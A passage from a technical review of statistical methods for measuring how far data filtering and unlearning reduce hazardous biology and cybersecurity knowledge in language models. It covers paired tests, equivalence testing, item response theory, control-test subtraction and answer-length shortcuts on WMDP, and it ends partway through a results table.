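A paired analysis looks at each question in turn. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let $p_{\text{lost}}$ be the share that only the baseline gets right and $p_{\text{gained}}$ the share that only the modified model gets right. Then

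$$d = p_{\text{lost}} - p_{\text{gained}}, \qquad SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{lost}} + p_{\text{gained}} - d^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, of 1,681 questions, the baseline alone answered 10.0% correctly and the filtered model alone answered 7.1% correctly. The drop is still 2.9 percentage points, but its standard error is 1.0 points instead of 1.6, and the 95% interval is 0.9 to 4.9 points. The same scores are now good evidence that the hazardous capability fell.

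An evaluator who has only the two standard errors can use the correlation between the models' question-by-question scores, which Miller recommends publishing:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_B^2 + SE_M^2 - 2\,SE_B\,SE_M\,\mathrm{Corr}(B, M)}$$

With standard errors of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for Anthropic's chance-corrected reduction would shrink from 22–44% to about 25–41%.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated answers. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Comparing two typical models' averages can detect a difference no smaller than about 11 points. Pairing lowers this minimum to about 8, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

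Pairing helps less when both models are mostly guessing. Suppose Anthropic's models knew 11.6% and 7.7% of the answers and guessed independently on the rest. They would disagree on about 36% of questions, nearly always because one guess was right and the other wrong. On 1,681 questions, pairing would lower the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. Pairing probably helps more with real models, since similar models tend to choose the same wrong options.

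Evaluators can reduce the noise from guessing by recording the probability a model gives to the correct option, instead of marking its top choice right or wrong. A model that gives the four options nearly equal probability then scores close to 0.25 on every question, instead of 1 on some and 0 on others. In an example by Miller with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds. He estimates that a test scored this way needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. With right-or-wrong marking, and if the models' results differ on 36% of questions, the same calculation gives about 3,100.

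These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If several come from the same research paper, a model that has learned the paper may get all of them right, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error on a reading test.

A paired analysis compares models on the same questions, but this doesn't remove random variation between training runs. Wang reduced part of this noise by averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints. However, checkpoints from one run can't be used to measure how much separate runs differ. That still requires several trained models per condition.

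### Showing that a control score has not changed

The claim that filtering caused "no significant drop" on the control tests needs the same scrutiny, because the model may have kept its abilities or the test may have been too imprecise to detect a loss. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes mistaking such results for proof of "no difference" as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

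No test can show that a change is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is probably too small to matter. The usual version, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin: the largest change that would be unimportant.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin, then whether they rule out an equally large rise.
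3. Claim equivalence only if the data rule out both.

With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose a control score falls from 60.0% to 59.4%, and the two models disagree on 14% of questions. The table shows the result for two test sizes, with a margin of ±2 points.

| Questions | 90% interval for the change | Significant drop? | Equivalent? |
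|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −3.4 to +2.2 | No | Not shown |
| 2,500 | −1.8 to +0.6 | No | Yes |

An evaluator could truthfully report "no significant drop" in both cases, but only the larger test rules out a loss of more than 2 points. Using a smaller test makes a finding of "no significant drop" more likely, even though it makes equivalence harder to show.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies equivalence testing to compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing their weights less precisely. He examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed about as well as the original. None had declared a margin in advance. If the true change is zero, the number of questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

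$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ the share of questions on which the models disagree. For MMLU, the compressed models in his data typically disagreed with the originals on 14% of questions. A margin of 2 points therefore calls for 2,164 questions and a margin of 1 point for 8,656. Paired models trained from scratch probably disagree more often than a model and its own compressed copy, so these figures are likely to be too low for filtering studies.

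Small question counts are a particular problem for controls close to the hazardous topic. One MMLU subject in Singh's data had 198 questions. At 14% disagreement, a test of that size could support a margin of about 6.6 points at best. It is therefore much easier to show that the overall MMLU score barely changed than to show the same for virology, where damage is most likely.

An unchanged average can hide large changes in which questions a model answers correctly. Singh found 145 comparisons, out of 1,707, in which the compressed model and the original had exactly the same score. In 128 of them, the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong after compression, and another 17% went from wrong to right. If the lost questions all concerned immunology, for example, the average would not show it.

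The margin should also be small compared with the suppression. Anthropic's hazardous score fell by 2.9 points, so a margin of 2 points on the controls would allow general damage about two thirds as large as the suppression. A margin of 1 point or less would be more convincing.

It also helps to check that the test can detect real damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) tests techniques that speed up a model, using a margin of 0.3 rating points fixed in advance. The study compared the model with itself, where the true difference is zero, and included two techniques already known to lower quality. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but its estimates of their sizes differed from earlier measurements by about a factor of two. A filtering study could run the same checks by comparing its baseline with a second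 baseline and with a slightly undertrained model.

### Subtracting the change on harmless questions

If an intervention has damaged the whole model, part of the fall in its hazardous score is general damage. Evaluators can try to remove that part by subtracting the change on a control test:

$$\text{net suppression} = (H_B - H_M) - (C_B - C_M)$$

Here $H$ is the score on hazardous questions and $C$ the score on harmless ones. Economists call this method difference in differences. For Zephyr, RMU lowered the biology score by 32.5 points and MMLU by 1.0, for a net suppression of 31.5 points. The older method SCRUB lowered them by 19.9 and 6.9 points, for a net suppression of 13.0. Subtracting the MMLU drop widens RMU's lead, because about a third of SCRUB's drop in biology may have been general damage.

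The calculation assumes that general damage would lower both scores equally, which makes the choice of control very important. RMU's results on Zephyr allow at least three answers:

| Control test | Drop on control | Net suppression, points | Net chance-corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 1.0 | 31.5 | 81% |
| MMLU college biology | 4.9 | 27.6 | 73% |
| MMLU virology | 26.5 | 6.0 | −13% |

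The last column subtracts the chance-corrected reduction on the control from the 84% reduction on hazardous biology. With virology as the control, the difference is negative because RMU removed 97% of Zephyr's virology score above chance. Some textbook virology is part of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, so subtracting the virology reduction counts intended suppression as general damage, and the negative result doesn't show that RMU failed to suppress hazardous knowledge. Using all of MMLU as the control has the opposite weakness, because its average hides most of the damage to virology.

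Filler text or chance variation between training runs can also distort the result. One of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 7.0 points above the baseline on LAMBADA and 9.0 points below it on hazardous biology. Subtracting the LAMBADA gain from the biology change would increase the measured suppression to 16.0 points, but there is no evidence that filtering removed that much biology knowledge.

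The two tests must also use the same scale. For prose and code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They converted it into a score of 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the baseline's. A 5% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.95, but this doesn't mean the model has lost 5% of its ability to program, so subtracting that 5% from a 33% reduction in accuracy would make no sense.

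Subtracting the control's drop also adds noise. If each drop has an independent standard error of 0.57 points, the net figure has a standard error of 0.80. When the control hardly changed, it is usually better to report the two results side by side. The net figure is mainly useful for judging how selective an intervention is. It does not measure safety, since general damage may also make a model less useful to an attacker.

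### Measuring damage by distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, avoid depending on a single control by measuring the change at many distances from the removed topic. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, which produced 584 distinct topics.
2. A search program found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic.
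3. Claude extracted the main facts from each article and wrote five four-option questions about them.
4. The researchers tested models before and after unlearning and averaged the drop in accuracy at each distance.

The test has 352,961 distinct questions. To measure distance, software converts each article into a list of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The damage at distance $x$ from a removed topic $t$ is then

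$$R(x) = \text{average of } \left[S_B(a) - S_M(a)\right] \text{ over articles } a \text{ at distance } x \text{ from } t$$

where $S_B(a)$ and $S_M(a)$ are the two models' scores on questions about article $a$.

Rinberg and colleagues also use an article's rank in the search results as a measure of distance. For influenza B virus, the first ten results include other influenza viruses, results 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and later results include lists of films. Ranks are less comparable between topics, because the 400th result for influenza may still be related to it, while the 50th result for a subject with few articles may already be off topic. Human judges agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when comparing a very close article with a distant one, but only at chance level when both were distant.

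The researchers applied the test to eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. All eight were much less accurate than the baseline on topics close to the removed ones, but their results differed on more distant topics. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one without the hazardous knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. GradDiff, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly and other text well, and TAR, which is designed to make the suppression hard to undo, caused steep drops in accuracy at every distance. Circuit breaking left accuracy near the baseline on distant topics.

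Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU reported only minimal losses. The curve is more informative because it separates damage close to the target, some of which may be unavoidable, from damage to unrelated subjects. For GradDiff and TAR, much of the fall on hazardous questions may be general damage, which subtracting the fall on the control should remove. For ELM, this subtraction would change the result little if the control were far from the target, but a good deal if it were close.

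The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM's curves were nearly identical on four models, and RMU's on two. During unlearning, accuracy fell steadily from one checkpoint to the next with RMU, while with ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. Two teams using the same method could therefore report different side effects just because they stopped at different points.

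Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about closely related topics. They conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. That may be right, but the two sets of questions also differ in how well a model could score by favoring certain letters. The correct answer is C for 44.1% of the RippleBench questions and B for 37.6%, so a model that always chose C would score 44.1%. They argue that this bias doesn't affect differences between models, since all the models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change how often a model picks each letter.

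## How question difficulty changes the measured reduction

The chance-corrected reduction adjusts for guessing but not for question difficulty, so two tests on the same subject can give very different reductions for the same pair of models.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Researchers have adapted it to AI, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reviews several studies that applied it to language models. For four-option questions, a simple version is

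$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta$ the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question, and $c$ the chance level, 0.25. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and $P$ depends only on the gap between them. $P$ is 62.5% when they are equal, approaches 100% when ability is far above difficulty, and approaches 25% when it is far below.

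Fuller versions of the formula above add a discrimination parameter, which *Enhanced Learning with Web-Assisted Education* (2013) describes as measuring how well a question separates students of different ability. The version used here sets it to 1 for every question.

Suppose an intervention lowers a model's ability from 1 to 0. The table shows the results of five hypothetical tests, each made up of questions of a single difficulty. The last column gives the number of questions an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, if the scores before and after the intervention vary independently.

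| Difficulty | Baseline (%) | Modified (%) | Drop, points (before rounding) | Chance-corrected reduction | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 2.2 | 3% | 770 |
| −1 | 91.1 | 79.8 | 11.2 | 17% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 18.4 | 39% | 105 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 33.9 | 11.2 | 56% | 290 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 2.2 | 62% | 6,400 |

The loss of ability is the same in every row, but the tests rank differently on the two measures. The drop in points is largest when the difficulty lies halfway between the two models' abilities. The chance-corrected reduction keeps rising as the questions get harder, toward a limit of 63%. On very hard questions, the score above chance is roughly proportional to $e^{\theta - b}$, so losing one unit of ability divides it by $e$, about 2.7, which is a 63% reduction. On very easy questions, both models answer nearly every question correctly, so this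 reduction is tiny.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger unlearning. This works when two methods are applied to the same baseline and tested on the same questions, but it can mislead when either differs, because the same loss of capability may appear as a 62% reduction on one test and a 3% reduction on another.

The formula also works in reverse. If $k$ is the share of questions a model answers without guessing, then $\theta - b = \ln\frac{k}{1-k}$, and the difference between two models' values is the fall in ability. Applied to the results in the previous section, it gives:

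| Comparison | Chance-corrected reduction | Fall in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | 33% | 0.45 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 42% | 0.67 |
| RMU on Zephyr, biology | 84% | 2.5 |
| RMU on Zephyr, cybersecurity | 83% | 2.0 |

After RMU, Zephyr scored 28.2% in cybersecurity, which is so close to chance that, given sampling error alone, the fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.0. The half-unit difference between biology and cybersecurity could easily be noise.

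The calculation also assumes that all the questions in a test are equally difficult, but real tests mix easy and hard ones. In an extreme case, half of a test's questions might have difficulty −3 and half difficulty 4. A model with ability 1 would score 63.6%, almost exactly Zephyr's starting score in biology. If its ability fell to 0, it would still score 61.4%, and the formula would convert that drop in score to a fall in ability of only 0.12 instead of 1. A mid-range baseline score therefore doesn't guarantee that a test can detect a loss. Whether it can depends on how many of its questions are moderately difficult for the model.

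### Floor and ceiling effects

On 1,000 questions of difficulty 4, the expected drop of 2.2 points has a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 6.1, so a typical result would not show whether the intervention had any effect. The chance-corrected reduction is even less precise, with an expected value of 62% and a standard error of about 42 percentage points.

A drop of 2.2 points near the ceiling is much easier to detect than one near the floor. On 1,000 questions of difficulty −3, its standard error is only 0.7 points, because both models answer nearly everything correctly and guessing has little effect on their scores. Near the floor, most correct answers are guesses, which add noise but no information. However, the drop near the ceiling looks unimportant, so an evaluator would be confident that the model had lost something but would probably underestimate how much.

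Education researchers find questions like these in ordinary exams. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) estimated the difficulty of one question on an astronomy test at 21. Only 11% of students answered it correctly after taking the course, and the reasoning it requires challenges many professional astronomers. Success on it was so weakly related to ability that it gave almost no useful information about the students. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) kept 124 of 180 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On one of the rejected questions, people with abilities anywhere from −3 to 3 had about the same chance of answering correctly.

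Easy questions are useful for testing whether an intervention has removed nearly all of a capability. If ability falls from 1 to −5, the score on questions of difficulty −3 drops from 98.7% to 33.9%, while the score on questions of difficulty 4 drops only from 28.6% to 25.0%. A chance-level score on hard questions is therefore weak evidence of complete removal, since the baseline was already near chance. The evidence is much stronger when the baseline almost always got the questions right.

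Difficulty also affects the control test. Suppose an intervention lowers the model's ability by one unit in every subject, hazardous or not. If the hazardous questions have difficulty 0.5 and the control questions −3, the hazardous score falls by 18.4 points and the control score by 2.2. Subtracting the control drop from the hazardous drop gives a net suppression of 16.2 points, which comes entirely from the mismatch in difficulty. Choosing control questions that the baseline answers correctly about as often as the hazardous ones would largely prevent this.

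### Testing only what the baseline got right

Some of the baseline's correct answers were lucky guesses. Because a model can't lose knowledge it never had, testing the modified model only on questions that the baseline answered correctly helps to measure what was removed, but it still includes the questions that the baseline guessed.

Suppose a baseline model reliably answers 400 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the other 600, getting 150 of those right. The evaluator keeps only the 550 questions it answered correctly and gives them to a second model that reliably answers the same 400. The second model guesses on the remaining 150 and gets about 37 right. It misses about 113 questions, or 20%, so it appears to have lost knowledge that the baseline has. On the 450 discarded questions, it would have guessed about 113 correctly, which would have offset the loss.

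The error grows as the baseline's accuracy gets closer to chance. By the simple guessing formula, the baseline in Anthropic's filtering study could answer about 11.6% of the questions without guessing. A second model that could answer exactly the same questions without guessing would still miss 49% of the questions that this baseline got right. If the baseline could answer 90% without guessing, the second model would miss only 2%.

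Running the baseline again doesn't necessarily reveal its lucky guesses, because a model that always picks its most probable option will repeat them every time. But even a harmless change to the weights can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Singh's compressed models, which had undergone no unlearning, typically gave different answers from the originals on 14% of MMLU questions.

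One remedy is to select questions using one set of the baseline's answers and measure the loss using another. An evaluator could ask the baseline every question twice, with the options in a different order the second time, then select questions using the first round and score the baseline on the second. In the example, the baseline would then score about 80% on the selected questions instead of 100%, and the false loss would disappear. Reordering the options won't make the two guesses fully independent if the model chose an option because of its wording. It is safer to split the questions on each topic, using half to find which topics the baseline knows and the other half to measure how much the modified model lost on those topics.

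Another remedy is to give the selected questions to a second unmodified model. Suppose an intervention halves the number of questions the baseline can answer without guessing, to 200. The modified model would then score 52% on the 550 selected questions. The chance-corrected reduction is 64% when measured against the baseline's perfect score, but 50%, the correct figure, when measured against the second unmodified model's score of 80%.

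For a filtering study, the second model would be another model trained from scratch on unfiltered data. For an unlearning study, it could be a copy of the baseline that received the same amount of further training on harmless text. The simplest solution is to score every question, which avoids the selection error.

### Larger losses where the baseline was better

Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the chain. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used a split sample to study how the baseline model's skill relates to the skill lost through filtering, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with and without viral proteins and compared the models' errors on 30 groups of viruses, nearly all of them biological families.

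If the unfiltered model happened to do unusually well on the proteins sampled from one family, its estimated error for that family would be too low and the estimated loss from filtering too high. Such luck could make filtering appear to cause larger losses on families that the unfiltered model predicts well. Maiwald and colleagues therefore split each family's proteins in half, estimating the unfiltered model's error on one half and the loss from filtering on the other.

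The relationship held in models of 3 billion parameters, where the rank correlation between the unfiltered model's error and the loss from filtering was −0.52, and in models of 650 million parameters, where it was −0.51. A rank correlation compares only the order of the families and runs from −1 to 1, so these values indicate a moderate tendency for filtering to cause a larger loss where the unfiltered model made smaller errors. Both correlations had p-values of 0.004, which Maiwald and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

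Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, are the clearest case. The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model predicted them better than any other family, and with a slightly narrower filter they accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. They can't explain the correlation on their own, because in a ranking they are only one of 30 groups.

Splitting the proteins removes the effect of chance in sampling, but chance in training can still affect the result because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per condition. If the unfiltered model happened to come out of training better on one family, that advantage would appear in both halves and would again make the loss look larger for families where the baseline did well. Training a second unfiltered model would show how much of the correlation comes from this chance advantage.

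The result fits item response theory, which predicts small drops when a model's accuracy is already near the floor. A small drop on questions about a virus family may therefore mean either that the filter removed little of the baseline's capability or that the baseline had little to begin with.

### Why larger models seem to lose more

Larger models usually know more, so the same reasoning might explain why filtering seems to have a larger effect on them. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported this trend in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found it in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion.

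Suppose filtering always lowers ability by one unit, and larger models differ only in starting with higher ability. On questions of difficulty 1, baselines with abilities of −2, 0 and 1.5 would lose 2.2, 11.2 and 18.4 points, which are chance-corrected reductions of 62%, 56% and 39%. A higher baseline can therefore increase the drop in points while decreasing the share lost. If the share lost also grows, the higher baseline cannot fully explain the result.

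Both the filtered and unfiltered protein models improved with size, and the gap between them grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins and laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, about 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231, so filtering had almost no effect on how much the models improved with size there.

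The share of performance lost also seems to have grown with model size. Filtering had no measurable effect on mutation predictions at 8 million and 35 million parameters, but it lowered the correlation by 0.124 at 3 billion. These results would not show a growing share if the smallest models had almost no skill at this task, because filtering would have had little to remove.

A more direct test holds size constant and lets the baseline improve through training. Maiwald and colleagues saved copies of their 650-million-parameter models during training. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models' prediction error on viral proteins grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Over the last 50,000 steps, the unfiltered model's error fell by 0.037 and the filtered model's by only 0.010. Model size can't explain the widening gap because it didn't change. The unfiltered model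 was still learning from viral proteins that were missing from the filtered model's training data.

Roland and colleagues' experiment, which kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language, is harder to interpret. Their compute ratio already divides by the performance of a baseline of the same size, so it measures something closer to a share, and it still fell as the models grew. They speculate that small baselines improve on a technical subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. Larger baselines, they suggest, learn more of the subject itself, and a filtered model can't make up for that.

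In that experiment, however, larger models also trained on more text, and the sensitive subjects always supplied 1% as much text as the general data. Filtering therefore removed about 2.4 million tokens per subject for the 50-million-parameter model and about 250 million for the 5-billion-parameter model. Some of the growing effect may come from removing a hundred times as much text. The protein study avoids this problem because all its models trained on the same number of tokens.

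Rising baselines thus explain much of the trend, though models probably don't all lose the same amount of ability. A good further test would compare models of different sizes at the point in training where their unfiltered versions perform equally well on the removed subject. If the larger model still lost more, that would mean size itself affects the loss.

### Scoring separate concepts

A single ability score doesn't show which parts of a subject a model has lost. Suppose a test covers four topics equally and the baseline scores 85% on each. One removal method lowers all four scores to 55%, while another lowers two to 25% and leaves the other two at 85%. Both average 55%, but the second method leaves the model's hazardous knowledge of two topics intact.

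Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) address this in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* with cognitive diagnosis, a method teachers use to work out which concepts a student has mastered. Their system, UNCD, treats the baseline and each partly or fully unlearned version as a student. A table links every question to the concepts it tests, and a small neural network uses each model's right and wrong answers to estimate its mastery of each concept. Like the formula above, the network uses the gap between ability and difficulty, but it has separate ability and difficulty values for every concept.

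Lang and colleagues built the test for cybersecurity, using a public catalog of attack techniques. It has about 26,000 easy questions that each cover a single technique, and about 8,000 hard ones that describe scenarios involving two techniques on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. Lang's team then applied eight unlearning methods to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

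Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, a method designed to do less damage to the rest of the model, lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The diagnosis showed that knowledge of some areas, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, had survived. In another comparison, a version of negative preference optimization reduced mastery fairly evenly across areas, while a version of gradient ascent reduced it much more in some areas than in others.

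Average mastery adds little to average accuracy. The two had a correlation of 0.93 (p = 0.03), though a p-value that large for so high a correlation suggests only about five data points. The diagnosis also gives a profile across concepts, but an evaluator can get a rough version of that by reporting accuracy for each topic. The extra modeling is most useful when questions involve several concepts at once or when some topics have harder questions than others. With either method, the score for a topic with only a handful of questions will be uncertain.

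### How hard the biology tests are for current models

Whether a biology test can show a reduction depends on the model being tested. WMDP's biology questions suited the small models in the filtering studies reasonably well, though Anthropic's baseline was already close to the floor. Yi-34B scored 75.3% in 2024. Today's leading models are far more capable than Yi-34B and probably answer most of the questions correctly, which would put them near the ceiling. WMDP could still show a very large loss in such a model, but it would be a poor way to detect a modest one.

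The Virology Capabilities Test asks specialized questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports from the original study that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. A baseline score of 43.8% leaves room to measure a large reduction, provided the test's chance level is well below it. Newer models may score considerably higher.

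The questions were also much harder for the experts than for the model, so evaluators can't use human scores to judge how hard questions are for a model. A model that has read most of the literature may score near the ceiling on a set that experts label "hard" and near the floor on some questions that people find easy.

Wang, Xu and colleagues test a different skill in *BioSecBench-Function*. They give AI agents published experimental data and ask them to work out a biological function, such as how a mutation affects drug resistance. An agent is a model working through software that lets it use tools, and the same model can perform differently with different software. The researchers ran each of the benchmark's 111 tasks three times on 22 combinations of model and software. Pass rates ranged from 25.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 50.3% for Claude Opus 5 and averaged 37.6%.

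Current models score high enough on these tasks to show a reduction, and guessing should help much less than on a four-option test because most tasks ask for a specific result. But with only 111 tasks, each scored as pass or fail, a fall from 50% to 35% would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the two models' results were treated as independent. Running each task several times and comparing the models task by task would reduce that margin.

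Individual tasks show floor effects and negative discrimination. In one task, the data on whether a coronavirus variant escapes an antibody were inconclusive, and the right answer was to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 failed all eight of its scored attempts, so with Opus 5 as the baseline, this task could not show a loss, however much knowledge an intervention removed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model overall, passed five of six attempts. A question has negative discrimination when weaker models answer it better than stronger ones, and a fall in ability could even raise the score on it. On two other tasks, which required agents to allow for noisy or unreliable data, Opus 5 passed nine times out of nine, so those tasks could reveal a large loss.

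Wang and colleagues chose tasks partly because earlier agents had failed them, which is the reverse of testing only what the baseline got right. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the same agents would do a little better on a second attempt. If an evaluator chose tasks this way and reused the original failures as the baseline's score, the baseline would look too weak and the measured suppression would be too small.

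The main pass rate excludes refused tasks, so refusals can change the difficulty of the test. Opus 4.8 scored 100% on transmissibility tasks with one set of software and 58% with another. The first score was higher because the model refused tasks that it attempted and failed with the second set. A modified model that refuses more of the hard tasks could seem to have lost no capability, so it and the baseline need to be scored on the same tasks.

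The benchmark also supplies much of the information an agent needs, so removing facts about viruses from a model might barely change its score. A drop in score might reflect weaker reasoning instead of lost knowledge, since Wang and colleagues attribute some failures to poor scientific judgment, such as drawing firm conclusions from weak data.

### Hard to answer and hard to unlearn

A question can be hard for a model to answer, and separately, its answer can be hard to remove. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard an answer would be to remove before any unlearning.

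For each piece of information, researchers identified the circuit, which is the set of connections inside the model that most affect the answer, and compared it with the circuits of two reference groups of information, one that earlier unlearning had removed easily and one that had resisted removal. Easily removed information tended to depend on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while resistant information depended on longer pathways that reached the later layers.

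The main experiment used invented biographies of authors. The score was 100 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the original text, so a higher score meant better unlearning. The average score across four methods was 57.8 on the standard set, 61.1 on a set predicted from the circuits to be easy to unlearn, and 43.7 on a set predicted to be hard. With the same methods, choosing different facts lowered the average by 14.1 points or raised it by 3.3. Cheng and colleagues did not test biological knowledge, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

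In the item response theory formula, $b$ is how difficult a question is to answer, while a question's resistance to unlearning affects how far the ability $\theta$ falls for that question. Suppose two questions have difficulty 0.5 and the baseline has ability 1, which gives it a 71.7% chance of answering either one. If unlearning lowers the relevant ability by 1 for the first question and by only 0.3 for the second, the expected drops are 18.4 and 5.4 percentage points, a difference that could not have been predicted from the baseline's score.

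The two kinds of difficulty may well be related. Questions about facts that appear often in the training data are probably easy to answer, and those facts may also be hard to remove because the model can reach them in many ways. A test made up of such questions would show a small reduction, partly because of the ceiling and partly because the knowledge had survived. An evaluator can separate these two causes by comparing questions that the baseline answers correctly at the same rate and checking whether accuracy falls less on some than on others.

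### Choosing questions that can show a reduction

An evaluator should estimate difficulty with models that are not in the final comparison. Several unmodified models of roughly the baseline's ability would work, since averaging their results on each question reduces the influence of lucky guesses. Running weaker and stronger models as well would reveal questions on which the stronger models score the same as the weaker ones or worse. The evaluator should inspect these questions and usually drop them.

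On a four-option test, the best questions for detecting a modest reduction are those the baseline answers correctly about three quarters of the time. If ability falls by one unit, an evaluator could detect the drop with about 150 questions or fewer at any difficulty where the baseline is right 58% to 91% of the time. A few hundred well-chosen questions can therefore be more useful than several thousand that are mostly too hard.

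The test should also include a separate block of questions that the baseline almost always answers correctly, to check any claim that the knowledge is entirely gone. Very hard questions are worth including if they cover the most dangerous knowledge, but a low score on them is weak evidence that the intervention worked unless the baseline did clearly better than chance.

Selecting questions by difficulty can change which topics the test covers. If most questions about one virus family are too hard for the pilot models, dropping them means the test no longer measures knowledge of that family. The evaluator can set a minimum number of questions per topic and write new ones where too few remain. If the baseline still scores at chance on a topic, the results should list that topic as untested.

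The evaluator should finalize the list of questions before the modified model answers any of them. Choosing questions by how much the modified model's score fell would favor facts that were easy to unlearn and questions it got wrong by chance. If a question later turns out to have a wrong answer key, the evaluator should remove it for both models and report the scores with and without it.

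## Question format, shortcuts and overlap with the test

Even a suitably difficult question can give away its answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The correct option is often the longest, probably because question writers add qualifications to make it strictly accurate. Length is therefore a shortcut, a cue that a model can use without knowing any biology.

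### What a 46% shortcut score implies

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the baseline passed 50% on the full set of 1,273 questions, and it finished at 52.79%. A model that always picked the longest option would score 46%, less than seven points below the baseline. A model that had lost its hazardous knowledge but used this rule would therefore score no lower than 46%, however good the filter was.

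The filtered models actually fell further. The one with the strong filter throughout scored 39.91%, so it can't have chosen the longest option every time. Zephyr scored even lower after RMU, at 31.2%. But a model might use shortcuts on some questions and guess on others, which would put its floor somewhere above 25%. The reduction for the strong filter depends heavily on where that floor is:

| Assumed floor | Share of the baseline's score above the floor that was lost |
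|---|---|
| 25% | 46% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 35% | 72% |
| 39% | 93% |

The usual calculation, with a floor of 25%, understates how much knowledge the filter removed if both models use shortcuts equally often, and overstates it if only the baseline uses them. In an extreme case, if neither model knew any of the answers but the baseline always picked the longest option while the modified model guessed at random, the score would drop by 21 points without any loss of knowledge.

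The 46% figure doesn't show that either model used length, since a model could reach 50% through knowledge alone. An evaluator could check for reliance on length by comparing a model's accuracy on questions where the longest option is correct with its accuracy on the rest. Much higher accuracy on the first group would suggest that the model uses length, unless those questions are easier for other reasons.

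### Removing questions that models can guess

One of O'Brien and colleagues' two remedies was to remove questions that models could answer from the options alone:

1. They gave three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, the four options for each question but not the question itself. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%.
2. They labeled a question as a shortcut question if all three models chose the correct option. This was true of 405 questions, or 31.81%.
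3. They kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. If the three models' correct answers had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions. The models were probably responding to the same cues.

The scores below are percentages, with an ordinary open model from Meta for comparison.

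| Model | All 1,273 | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
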